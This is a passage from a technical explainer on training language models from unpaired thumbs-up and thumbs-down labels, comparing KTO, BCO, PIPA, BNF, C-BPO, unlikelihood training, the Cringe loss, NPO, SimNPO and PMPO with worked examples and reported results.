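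$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The last prompt is paired with the first output, and every example in the batch uses the same $\hat z_0$. If the mismatched log-ratios in a batch of four are 4, −1, 3 and 2, their average is 2, so $\hat z_0 = 2$. If they are −5, −1, 1 and −3, their average is −2, which is raised to zero, so $\hat z_0 = 0$.

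The matched outputs would be a poor choice for this average because people often picked them for being very good or very bad, and training moves their log-ratios much further than those of ordinary text. Using mismatched outputs requires one extra forward pass and at least two examples per batch.

The estimate has errors in both directions. Replacing negative averages with zero biases it upwards. But the policy may learn to avoid a bad output after any prompt, even an unrelated one, which pulls the average down. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that people also judge an answer against whatever they have recently seen, but this analogy gives no reason to expect people's errors to match those in the estimate.

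The mismatched average is also a doubtful measure of the KL divergence, because the policy would almost never answer a complaint with a soup recipe. It seems closer to measuring how much training has raised the probability of this general sort of text, whatever the prompt. That may still be a useful baseline, since training should raise the probability of a good answer more than that of unrelated text.

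During training, KTO treats $z_0$ as a fixed number and passes no gradient through it, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say is for stability. Judging from the formula, a gradient through $z_0$ would probably be risky because the loss on a bad output falls when $z_0$ rises. The policy could then reduce its loss by drifting away from the reference model in general. With the mismatched estimate, it would drift by making unrelated outputs more likely, such as a soup recipe in answer to a complaint.

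This choice limits what the reference point can do. As intended, the loss does not reward blunt changes. If the model raises the probability of a good reply by shifting its whole style, $z_0$ rises too, and the reply gains nothing relative to it. But the gradient always points towards a good output and away from a bad one, and $z_0$ affects only the size of the step. A rising $z_0$ can even prolong the push towards a good output by keeping that output near the steepest part of the curve. Whatever the model learns about *why* an output is good must therefore come mostly from the contrast between good and bad examples.

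KTO's $z_0$ does not replace the partition function $Z(x)$. The partition function can make the optimal policy lower the probability of an approved answer, but KTO never lowers it, because no value of $z_0$ reverses the direction of its update.

A trainer can set $z_0$ to zero and save the extra computation if SFT on the same good outputs came first and the resulting model serves as the reference. The policy has already learned the good examples, so further training mainly moves probability from the bad ones to many other outputs, which hardly changes the divergence. If there was no SFT, or it used different data, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise estimating $z_0$. Their experiment with $z_0$ fixed at zero fits this advice. The model's earlier SFT had used UltraChat, not UltraFeedback, and fixing $z_0$ lowered the score by about four points on each test.

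### Weighting good and bad labels

Real logs rarely contain equal numbers of good and bad labels. For $n_D$ good examples and $n_U$ bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

With one good label for every ten bad ones and a weight of $\lambda_U = 1$ on bad examples, the weight on good examples should be between 10 and 15. This range comes from experiments rather than theory. On three datasets of human preferences, a 4:3 ratio of total weight on good examples to total weight on bad ones worked best, regardless of which class was rarer. On UltraFeedback, a 1:1 ratio worked best.

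Ratios above 1 favour good examples, the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suppose that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. They add that giving bad examples more total weight may work better when avoiding the worst outcomes matters more, as in preventing toxicity.

For a log with 9,000 harmless comments and 1,000 toxic ones, and $\lambda_D = 1$, the ordinary rule gives each toxic comment a weight of 6 to 9. Following the remark about toxicity would put the weight above 9, but this suggestion is untested. A harmless comment that a moderator removed by mistake would then count more than nine times as much as a correctly labelled harmless one.

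Ethayarajh and colleagues say the learning rate matters even more than the weights. They recommend starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the usual rate for DPO, because KTO's log-ratios tend to stay much smaller. This affects how to read other researchers' comparisons with KTO.

### BCO: a classifier inside the policy

Jung and colleagues start from classification instead of psychology. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), predicts whether an output has a good or a bad label, and uses the policy's implicit reward $\hat r$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, as the prediction:

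$$P(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \delta\big)$$

The implicit reward minus the shift $\delta$ is the *logit*, the number that a classifier passes through $\sigma$ to get a probability. Training minimises binary cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is $-\log\sigma(\hat r - \delta)$ for a good output and $-\log\sigma(\delta - \hat r)$ for a bad one.

With $\delta = 0$, a short proof connects this to DPO. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

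$$(1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} \;>\; 1 + e^{-(a+b)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b) > -\log\sigma(a+b)$. Let $a$ be the implicit reward of the preferred answer and $b$ the negative of the rejected answer's implicit reward. The left side is then the classification loss on the two answers separately, and the right side is the DPO loss on the pair. The classification loss is therefore always greater than the DPO loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

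At the start of training, the classification loss is 1.386 per pair and the DPO loss is 0.693, so the classification loss is a loose upper bound on the DPO loss. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound does not necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds.

The gap depends on the extra terms $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$. Subtracting the same $\delta$ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but alters these terms, and they are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. With unpaired labels there is no pair to take the midpoint of, so BCO uses averages over all good and all bad outputs:

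$$\delta = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

A moving average over recent batches keeps $\delta$ steady. Jung and colleagues call this the *reward shift*, and it serves as BCO's reference point.

The shift makes BCO behave more like DPO. Take the two policies with the same DPO loss in the earlier example, one with implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1 for the preferred and rejected answers, the other with −0.3 and −0.6. Without a shift, the classification loss is lower for the intended policy (1.243) than for the one that made both answers less likely (1.292). If $\delta$ is the midpoint of each policy's two rewards, the loss is 1.242 for both. Over a whole dataset the shift is an average, so differences between individual answers still affect the loss. But the loss no longer changes when all the labelled answers lose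 probability together, so the shift removes the partial protection against likelihood displacement that the classifier has without it.

Jung and colleagues regard this freedom as necessary. They point out that the average log-ratio over outputs drawn from the reference model equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. After SFT on the preferred answers, the training data roughly resemble the reference model's outputs, so the average implicit reward must fall for the policy to learn much. KTO's reference point cannot go below zero, so it cannot match a negative average reward.

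The two methods average over different text. KTO's definition uses outputs from the current policy, whose average log-ratio can never be negative, so zero is the right floor for them. But the labelled outputs in a log came from an earlier model or from people, and Jung and colleagues' average seems more relevant for those.

When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Capybara dialogue dataset, KTO's reference point fell to zero early and stayed there. They treat this as a flaw, but Ethayarajh and colleagues predict it when the model has first been through SFT on the preferred answers, as it had here. KTO ended up much closer to the reference model than BCO did, at about the same distance as the classifier without a shift.

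### How the two losses treat surprising labels

BCO and KTO also differ in the size of their gradients. For a good output whose implicit reward is $s$ above the reference point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output's log-probability has magnitude $\sigma(-s)$ in BCO and $\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)$ in KTO, ignoring $\beta$ and the weights.

| Implicit reward relative to the reference point | BCO | KTO |
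|---|---|---|
| −3 (policy has made the good output much less likely) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +3 (policy has made it much more likely) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The methods treat good outputs that the policy has already learned similarly, and they differ most on those it has failed to learn. BCO makes its strongest updates on these outputs, while KTO makes almost none. BCO's approach is better when the label is correct, but KTO's is better when the label is wrong, for example because someone clicked thumbs-up by mistake or because moderators missed a toxic comment and it was labelled harmless. Conversely, among bad outputs, BCO pushes hardest against those that the policy has made more likely.

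The experiments conflict on which shape is better. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' table, replacing $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$, the form BCO uses, lowered the score by 11 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. But in Jung and colleagues' chat tests, KTO and the classifier without a shift performed about equally well. This may be because Jung and colleagues' models had already learned the good outputs through SFT, leaving few of those outputs in the range where the two curves differ.

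With the shift, BCO beat KTO. Jung and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer2, in which annotators scored each answer for helpfulness. The team treated a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and 3 or less as a thumbs-down. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 20.9 before training, 23.4 after KTO and 28.6 after BCO. Both methods lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 31.4, KTO to 28.3 and BCO to 30.5.

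KTO might have done better with different settings. Jung and colleagues trained all methods at the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for these models, which is a tenth of what KTO's developers recommend. They also report setting $\lambda_U$, the weight on thumbs-down labels, to 1.58 to correct for imbalance. But only 39% of the labels were thumbs-up, so this would make the imbalance worse and give a weighted ratio of good to bad labels of about 0.4, far below the recommended range of 1 to 1.5. This may be an error in the write-up, because the same weight on the good labels would give a ratio of almost exactly 1.

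### When good and bad marks come from different prompts

The proof about BCO starts from pairs of outputs for the same prompt. It carries over to unpaired labels because the classification loss is the sum of an average over good outputs and an average over bad outputs, and neither depends on how the outputs are paired. But this sum bounds a DPO loss only if the good and bad outputs come from the same mix of prompts.

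Users' clicks may not meet this condition. For example, people might mostly give recipes a thumbs-up and legal advice a thumbs-down. The data would then contain few examples of good legal advice or bad recipes.

The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, corrected for this with *density-ratio weighting*. It multiplied the loss on each bad output by

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{good})}{p(x \mid \text{bad})}$$

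which is how much more common that type of prompt is among the good labels than among the bad ones. Suppose that recipe prompts make up 60% of the good labels and 20% of the bad ones, and legal prompts make up the rest. Each bad recipe answer gets a weight of 3 and each bad legal answer a weight of 0.5. Recipes then account for 60% of the weighted bad labels too, so the two groups match.

Listing the probability of every prompt is impossible, so the method estimated the ratio with another small classifier. This classifier used only a numerical summary of the prompt to predict whether the label was good. By Bayes' rule, its predicted odds are proportional to the ratio.

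The correction can only reweight examples already in the dataset. If all the legal answers have bad labels, their weight is zero, and the policy learns nothing about legal advice from them. If recipes have only good labels, there are no bad recipes to give more weight. The correction also loses information in cases like toxicity, where the prompts that lead to bad outputs matter most. The 2025 published version of BCO omits this weighting.

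### A baseline for each prompt, or for each token

KTO uses one reference point for a whole batch, and BCO uses one for the whole dataset. But a thumbs-up on a hard prompt is more informative than one on an easy prompt. *PIPA* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) lets the reference point depend on the prompt.

These methods treat alignment as the statistical problem of estimating how answers are distributed given that they are good. The standard solution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good answers alone. Bad answers can help only if a further assumption links them to the good ones, and the methods differ in which assumption they make.

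In this framework, KTO assumes that bad answers are distributed as the frozen reference model writes them. With the policy as the distribution of good answers, Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(u(x,y) - z(x)\big), \qquad z(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{bad} \mid x)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is KTO's curve, and the reference point is the log-odds that an answer to this prompt is bad. A reference point of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 against an answer being good, so only about 12% of answers are good. An answer with a log-ratio of 5 then has about a 95% chance of being good.

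Seen this way, KTO's choice of $z_0$ looks odd. $z_0$ can't be negative, which implies that at least half of all answers are bad. It also rises as the policy moves away from the reference model, even though the labels stay the same. The variant PIPA-N keeps the same assumption about bad answers but learns $P(\text{good} \mid x)$ from the labels, using an extra output layer on the model.

A second variant, PIPA-M, instead assumes that the reference model gives the distribution of all answers, good and bad together. The probability that an answer is good is then $P(\text{good} \mid x)$ times the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This result cannot exceed 1, so if 30% of answers to a prompt are good, no answer can be more than about 3.3 times as likely among the good answers as among all answers.

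PIPA-M's assumption seems more natural for a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If the reference model is the chatbot that wrote the answers, the liked and disliked answers together follow the reference model's own distribution, except for any skew from users choosing which answers to rate. PIPA-N's assumption suits a model that rarely writes good answers.

Both variants work token by token, so they can also use labels on individual steps of a solution. Wang and colleagues report gains of 3 to 10% over existing methods, including DPO and KTO, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. These problems are well suited to step labels, so the results are less informative about learning from thumbs-up clicks.

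*As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference model's probability for each token as the baseline. It starts from the simplest loss for separate labels, which raises the log-probability of good outputs and lowers that of bad ones, but models trained on that loss soon collapse.

A single token with probability $\pi$ shows why. The size of the gradient on the token's score is proportional to $1 - \pi$, whether training raises or lowers the probability. The gradient therefore shrinks as training raises $\pi$ towards 1, but it grows as training lowers $\pi$, from 0.5 at $\pi = 0.5$ to 0.99 at $\pi = 0.01$, so each decrease speeds up the next.

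Their *bidirectional negative feedback* (BNF) loss makes the force shrink in both directions. It is greatest where the policy's probability equals the reference model's and falls in a straight line on either side:

$$\text{force} = \begin{cases} \pi\,\dfrac{1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} & \text{if } \pi < \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \\[2ex] 1-\pi & \text{if } \pi \ge \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \end{cases}$$

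For a token with a reference probability of 0.4, the force starts at 0.6. It falls to 0.3 when training lowers the probability to 0.2, and to 0.06 at 0.04. It also falls to 0.3 if training raises the probability to 0.7. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long outputs from dominating.

BNF needs no $\beta$, no $z_0$ and no second answer. Like KTO, it stops reinforcing good tokens that have become very unlikely. As defined, it has no class weights, so a trainer with ten bad labels for every good one would have to add weights or resample the data. On WildBench, a test built from real users' questions, Gemma-2-9B reached almost the same Elo rating with BNF (1186) as with DPO (1181). Mao and colleagues put more emphasis on reasoning, where the model lost much less of its original ability with BNF than with DPO.

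All these losses need the log-probability of an output, which some models cannot compute. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over many steps, in no fixed order, so the product of next-token probabilities isn't available. ELBO-KTO, from *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), replaces each log-probability with a lower bound on it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and otherwise keeps KTO's loss. The difference between two lower bounds only approximates the log-ratio. The bounds are also estimated from randomly masked copies of the text, which makes them noisy, and the S-curve turns some of that noise into bias.

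### When the "bad" outputs are not really bad

The methods so far assume that an output labelled bad is actually bad. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, study a case where that assumption fails. They want a model to write like one particular user, so they label the user's own texts good and other people's texts bad. But most of the other people's reviews and headlines are competently written, so training against them teaches the model to avoid the qualities of a decent headline as well as other people's habits.

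Their method, C-BPO, treats the other users' texts as *unlabelled*: a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ resembles what the target user would write. If $\ell^-$ is BCO's loss for a bad label, its average over the mixture is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell^-] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^-] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{truly unlike}}[\ell^-]$$

Only the last average is wanted, and the other two are computable, so one can solve for it. With $\alpha = 0.25$, an average of 0.6 over the other users' texts and 0.9 over the user's own, the corrected value is $(0.6 - 0.25 \times 0.9)/0.75 = 0.5$. The full loss, with $\ell^+$ for BCO's loss on a good label, is

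$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^+] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell^-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^-]\Big\}$$

The maximum sets a lower bound on the loss. Without it, the loss could fall indefinitely, because the subtracted term keeps raising the probability of the user's own texts under the policy even when that probability is already high.

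To estimate $\alpha$, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's. They divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on held-out texts from the user. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.25. They also keep separate moving averages of the rewards for the user and for everyone else, so that having more texts from other people doesn't shift the reference point towards their rewards. BCO's formula already averages the two classes separately, so this changes how those averages are estimated from uneven batches.

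They tested five writing tasks by measuring how many words the model's text shared with what the user had really written (ROUGE-1). Three of them show the pattern:

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.203 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.191 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.197 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.215 |

KTO and BCO did worse than SFT on all five tasks, so false bad labels were worse than no bad labels. C-BPO did better than SFT on all five. The best value of $\alpha$ was higher when the other users resembled the target user, as the theory implies.

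The usual proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the user's texts are a random sample of the good texts in the mixture, which is plainly untrue of one person's writing. Ma and colleagues answer that the overlap is in features such as general competence, and they treat $\alpha$ as a coefficient to estimate or tune. The correction has a sensible motive and good results, but it is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

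A correction like C-BPO's could also work for Meta's chatbot data, where messages without a heart count as bad, if someone could estimate the share of those messages that users would have liked.

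## Learning from only good or only bad examples

KTO and BCO need both good and bad labels, but a moderation log has only bad ones and a set of heart reactions has only good ones. Training on only bad examples is much harder than training on only good ones.

With good examples, a trainer can use SFT, which minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its average over many examples is lowest when the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the examples. The average update therefore shrinks as the policy approaches that distribution.

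The obvious way to learn from bad examples is to reverse the sign and minimise $+\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which amounts to *gradient ascent* on the SFT loss. This objective has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Cutting an output's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by as much as cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million, although it makes far less practical difference. Mao and colleagues calculated that, for a single token, the gradient grows as the token becomes less likely.

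A bad example also doesn't show where the lost probability should go. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is bad. The model computes a score for each token, exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent lowers the bad token's score by 0.9 (one minus its probability) and raises the other two scores by 0.6 and 0.3 (their own probabilities). The new probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second token has lost probability although it wasn't marked as bad, and the first has gained more than the third lost.

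*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when training penalises a bad output, the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability, which it calls the *squeezing effect*. The effect is stronger when the bad output was already unlikely. Many comments in a moderation log would be unlikely, because people wrote them, not the model. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole outputs. A model trained on many such penalties may therefore become repetitive as well as less offensive.

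### Unlikelihood training and the Cringe loss

The first remedies gave the loss a floor. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each token $c$ that the model should avoid, they added the loss

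$$-\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The loss is zero when the bad token's probability is zero. The size of the gradient on the token's score equals its probability, so a bad token with a probability of 0.01 gets a gradient of size 0.01, compared with 0.99 under gradient ascent.

Welleck and colleagues didn't need labels, because a rule marked tokens as bad if they had already appeared in the text. They also trained on the correct next token at every step, which largely determines where the probability taken from the bad tokens goes. When the two losses have equal weight, the score of a token that is neither correct nor bad rises only if the bad token's probability is above 0.5. A log of removed comments contains no correct next token, so unlikelihood training on it would lack this guidance.

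Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, got the missing token from the model itself. For each token in a bad output, they sample an alternative from the model's own most likely predictions and train the model to score the alternative higher:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

Here $s^-$ is the score of the bad token and $s^+$ that of the sampled one. This is a preference loss on a pair of tokens, where the preferred token is sampled from the model during training. Its gradient shrinks once the bad token's score is well below the sampled token's. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the model must already be good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives.

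One experiment tested the Cringe loss on a chatbot with 400 million parameters, using toxic comments as prompts and training on safe and unsafe examples. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after Cringe training. In a further round, the classifier labelled the model's own replies and the model trained on those as well, which raised the figure to 99.9%. The same classifier labelled the replies and judged the results, but a separate check with Perspective API also favoured Cringe. Some of the safe replies were rather generic, such as an expression of sympathy followed by a question about pets.

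Both methods trained on good text at the same time, so neither shows that a model can learn from bad examples alone.

### NPO: DPO without the preferred answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied *unlearning* in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain documents, such as private records. The documents to forget are the bad examples. When they tried gradient ascent alone, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, the model's general ability fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*.

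Their alternative, NPO, deletes the preferred answer from the DPO loss. With $u(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of a bad output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, u(x,y)\big)\big]$$

It can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2q}{1+q}, \qquad q = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

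At the start of training the two models are equal, so $q = 1$ and the weight is 1. Once the output is a hundred times less likely, the weight is 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.02 with $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any $q$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Even a $\beta$ of 0.1 can restrain training, because the ratio is for the whole output. If training halves the probability of each token in a 100-token answer, the answer becomes $2^{100}$ times less likely and the weight falls to about 0.002.

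NPO slows the divergence without stopping it, because the loss reaches zero only when the bad output's probability does. Zhang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, under conditions that keep the examples nearly independent. The model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

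In a simplified calculation where each full-strength step lowers a bad output's log-ratio by 1, gradient ascent lowers it by 1,000 after 1,000 steps, while NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers it by about 53. After 10,000 steps, the reductions are 10,000 and about 76.

The main experiments used TOFU, a set of invented biographies of 200 authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. They used a statistical test to compare the result with a model that had not been trained on those authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as success. This standard is fairly lenient because a test can miss a real difference.

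When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO succeeded. At 10%, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining authors both forgot the targeted authors and kept most of the model's general ability. With a larger weight on the SFT term, the combination also worked at 50% and 90%.

The SFT term protected the model's other knowledge, and in the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much like a model never trained on information about them. The strongest evidence for NPO therefore comes from training on both bad and good examples. Fluent wrong answers are also suitable for unlearning, but a shop's customer service needs correct ones.

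### Later criticism of NPO

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by three of NPO's four inventors, reports several weaknesses in NPO. One is that the weight starts at 1 for every example, so early training is nearly the same as gradient ascent. Much of the damage to the model's general ability happened in those first epochs.

The reference model is also a poor guide to how much forgetting an example needs. Suppose two answers both have a probability of 0.001 after some training, but one started at 0.9 and the other at 0.01. The first is now 900 times less likely than before and the second only ten times, so NPO pushes the second down harder, even though the model is equally unlikely to write either. The model forgot strongly memorised answers least well under NPO. NPO also did worse on the shorter half of the answers, with a forgetting score of 0.58 compared with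 0.81 for the longer half.

Their variant, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with the log-probability per token and drops the reference model. On the 5% task, it raised the forgetting score from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99. General ability, which was 0.62 before unlearning, was almost the same with both methods (0.57 with NPO and 0.58 with SimNPO). The gain in retained knowledge was larger on a task of forgetting the Harry Potter books, where a score for knowledge that the model should have kept fell from 67.0 to 23.7 with NPO and to 48.3 with SimNPO.

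Results on news articles suggest that NPO mostly suppresses exact wording. It cut the model's score for verbatim recall from 58.3 to 2.5, but the score for knowledge of the articles' content fell only from 62.9 to 56.9. SimNPO lowered the knowledge score to 44.8, and a model never trained on the articles scored 33.3.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, object that NPO penalises every token of a bad example, including ordinary words that good text also needs. In their test on TOFU, NPO lowered the model's general ability from 0.76 to 0.11. Fan and colleagues saw a much smaller drop, probably because they trained with an SFT term alongside NPO.

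Zhou and colleagues asked ChatGPT to mark the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. General ability still fell by 74%. Adding an SFT loss on the remaining words reduced the decline but did not stop it. They attribute the remaining decline to the squeezing mechanism, since a model can make a word less likely by raising the scores of all the others. Their final method acts directly on the unwanted word's score, before the scores become probabilities, and it preserved far more of the model's ability.

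The same objection applies to toxicity. Most words in an abusive comment are harmless, so a penalty on the whole comment lowers the probability of words like "you" and "are" along with the insult.

### PMPO: removing bad outputs from the reference model

NPO starts from DPO and deletes a term. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, instead derive a loss for bad examples from a clear goal, namely to maximise the chance that the policy's output is good:

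$$\max_\pi \; \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$$

Their method, PMPO, uses *expectation-maximisation*, a standard technique that replaces a hard problem with two easier steps. For any distribution $q$ over outputs, the quantity above equals

$$\sum_y q(y) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{q(y)} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\pi(y \mid \text{good}, x)\big)$$

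where $p_\pi(y \mid \text{good}, x)$ is the distribution of the policy's good outputs. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the goal.

The expectation step sets the policy to the reference model and chooses $q$ so that the KL term is zero. By Bayes' rule, this $q$ is the reference model restricted to its good outputs:

$$\hat q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x, y')}$$

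The maximisation step holds $\hat q$ fixed and raises the lower bound by changing the policy. Only the bound's average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over $\hat q$ depends on the policy, so with good labels alone, this step is ordinary SFT on the reference model's good outputs.

Bad labels enter through a substitution, because the chance that an output is good is one minus the chance that it is bad. Let $B$ be the share of the reference model's outputs that are bad, and $t$ the distribution of those bad outputs. Then

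$$\hat q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - B\,t(y)}{1-B}$$

Put this into the average of $\log \pi_\theta$ and multiply everything by $(1-B)/B$. For a single prompt, the multiplication leaves the best policy unchanged. The average over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so the objective becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim t}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

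The first term is gradient ascent. The second comes out of the algebra with a definite weight, $1/B$, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace with one adjustable number $\beta$ for all prompts. Combining this with the objective for good examples gives the full PMPO objective, which training maximises:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

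Setting $\alpha = 1$ uses only good examples and $\alpha = 0$ only bad ones.

Take a prompt with three possible outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and mark only the third as bad. Then $B = 0.2$ and the derived weight is 5. Apart from a constant, the objective for bad examples is

$$0.5\beta \log \pi_1 + 0.3\beta \log \pi_2 + (0.2\beta - 1)\log \pi_3$$

With $\beta = 5$, the last term vanishes and the best policy has probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and, for the bad output, 0. The first two outputs keep their ratio of five to three, so the more likely one doesn't gain disproportionately. SFT on those two outputs has the same optimum. With $\beta = 10$, the best probabilities are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, so the bad output becomes about half as likely. When $\beta$ is below 5, the coefficient of $\log \pi_3$ is negative, so the objective grows without limit as $\pi_3$ approaches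 zero, which is the same problem as with gradient ascent.

PMPO reverses the usual direction of the KL penalty by averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. Its penalty becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to an output that the reference model can produce. In the example, the usual penalty would rise only to about 0.22 as the third output's probability fell to zero, so no weight on that penalty could stop the collapse.

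Up to a constant, PMPO's KL term is also the same as the SFT loss on unlabelled outputs from the reference model. PMPO therefore learns from bad examples by training on all of the reference model's outputs and subtracting the loss on the bad ones.

Using the same weight $\beta$ for all prompts is a weakness of the method, because the safe weight depends on how rare bad outputs are. For 48% of non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 produces at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples. If every prompt were equally likely to lead to toxic text, about 2.6% of continuations would be toxic, and $\beta$ would have to be about 39. A prompt that almost never leads to toxic text needs a higher weight, but the same weight would leave the policy almost unchanged on a prompt that usually does.

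### PMPO on robots and a chatbot

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run. For each situation, the policy generated four actions, and a learned value function marked the best two as good and the other two as bad. PMPO did as well as or better than MPO, the earlier algorithm it extends, and it learned well even from the bad actions alone.

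The KL weight hardly mattered when training used only good actions, but training on only bad actions needed a weight above 1 and could collapse quickly without the KL term. Half the actions were bad, so the derivation gives a weight of 2, which the main runs used. PRO likewise needed a stronger regulariser when its data contained very few good answers.

With both kinds of label, the same algebra gives a threshold of $(1-\alpha)/B$, which is 1 when $\alpha = B = 0.5$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used 0.5, which is below this threshold, so their objective had no maximum. Training still went well, probably because they regularly replaced the reference policy with a newer one before the objective could diverge.

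The robot-stacking experiment is closer to a log of clicks, because each recorded situation had only one action with one label. The data were 140,000 attempts by a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, many of them bad. A value function trained on all the attempts labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Imitation means copying all 140,000 attempts, and it serves the same purpose as the KL term.

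| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| Imitation, accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

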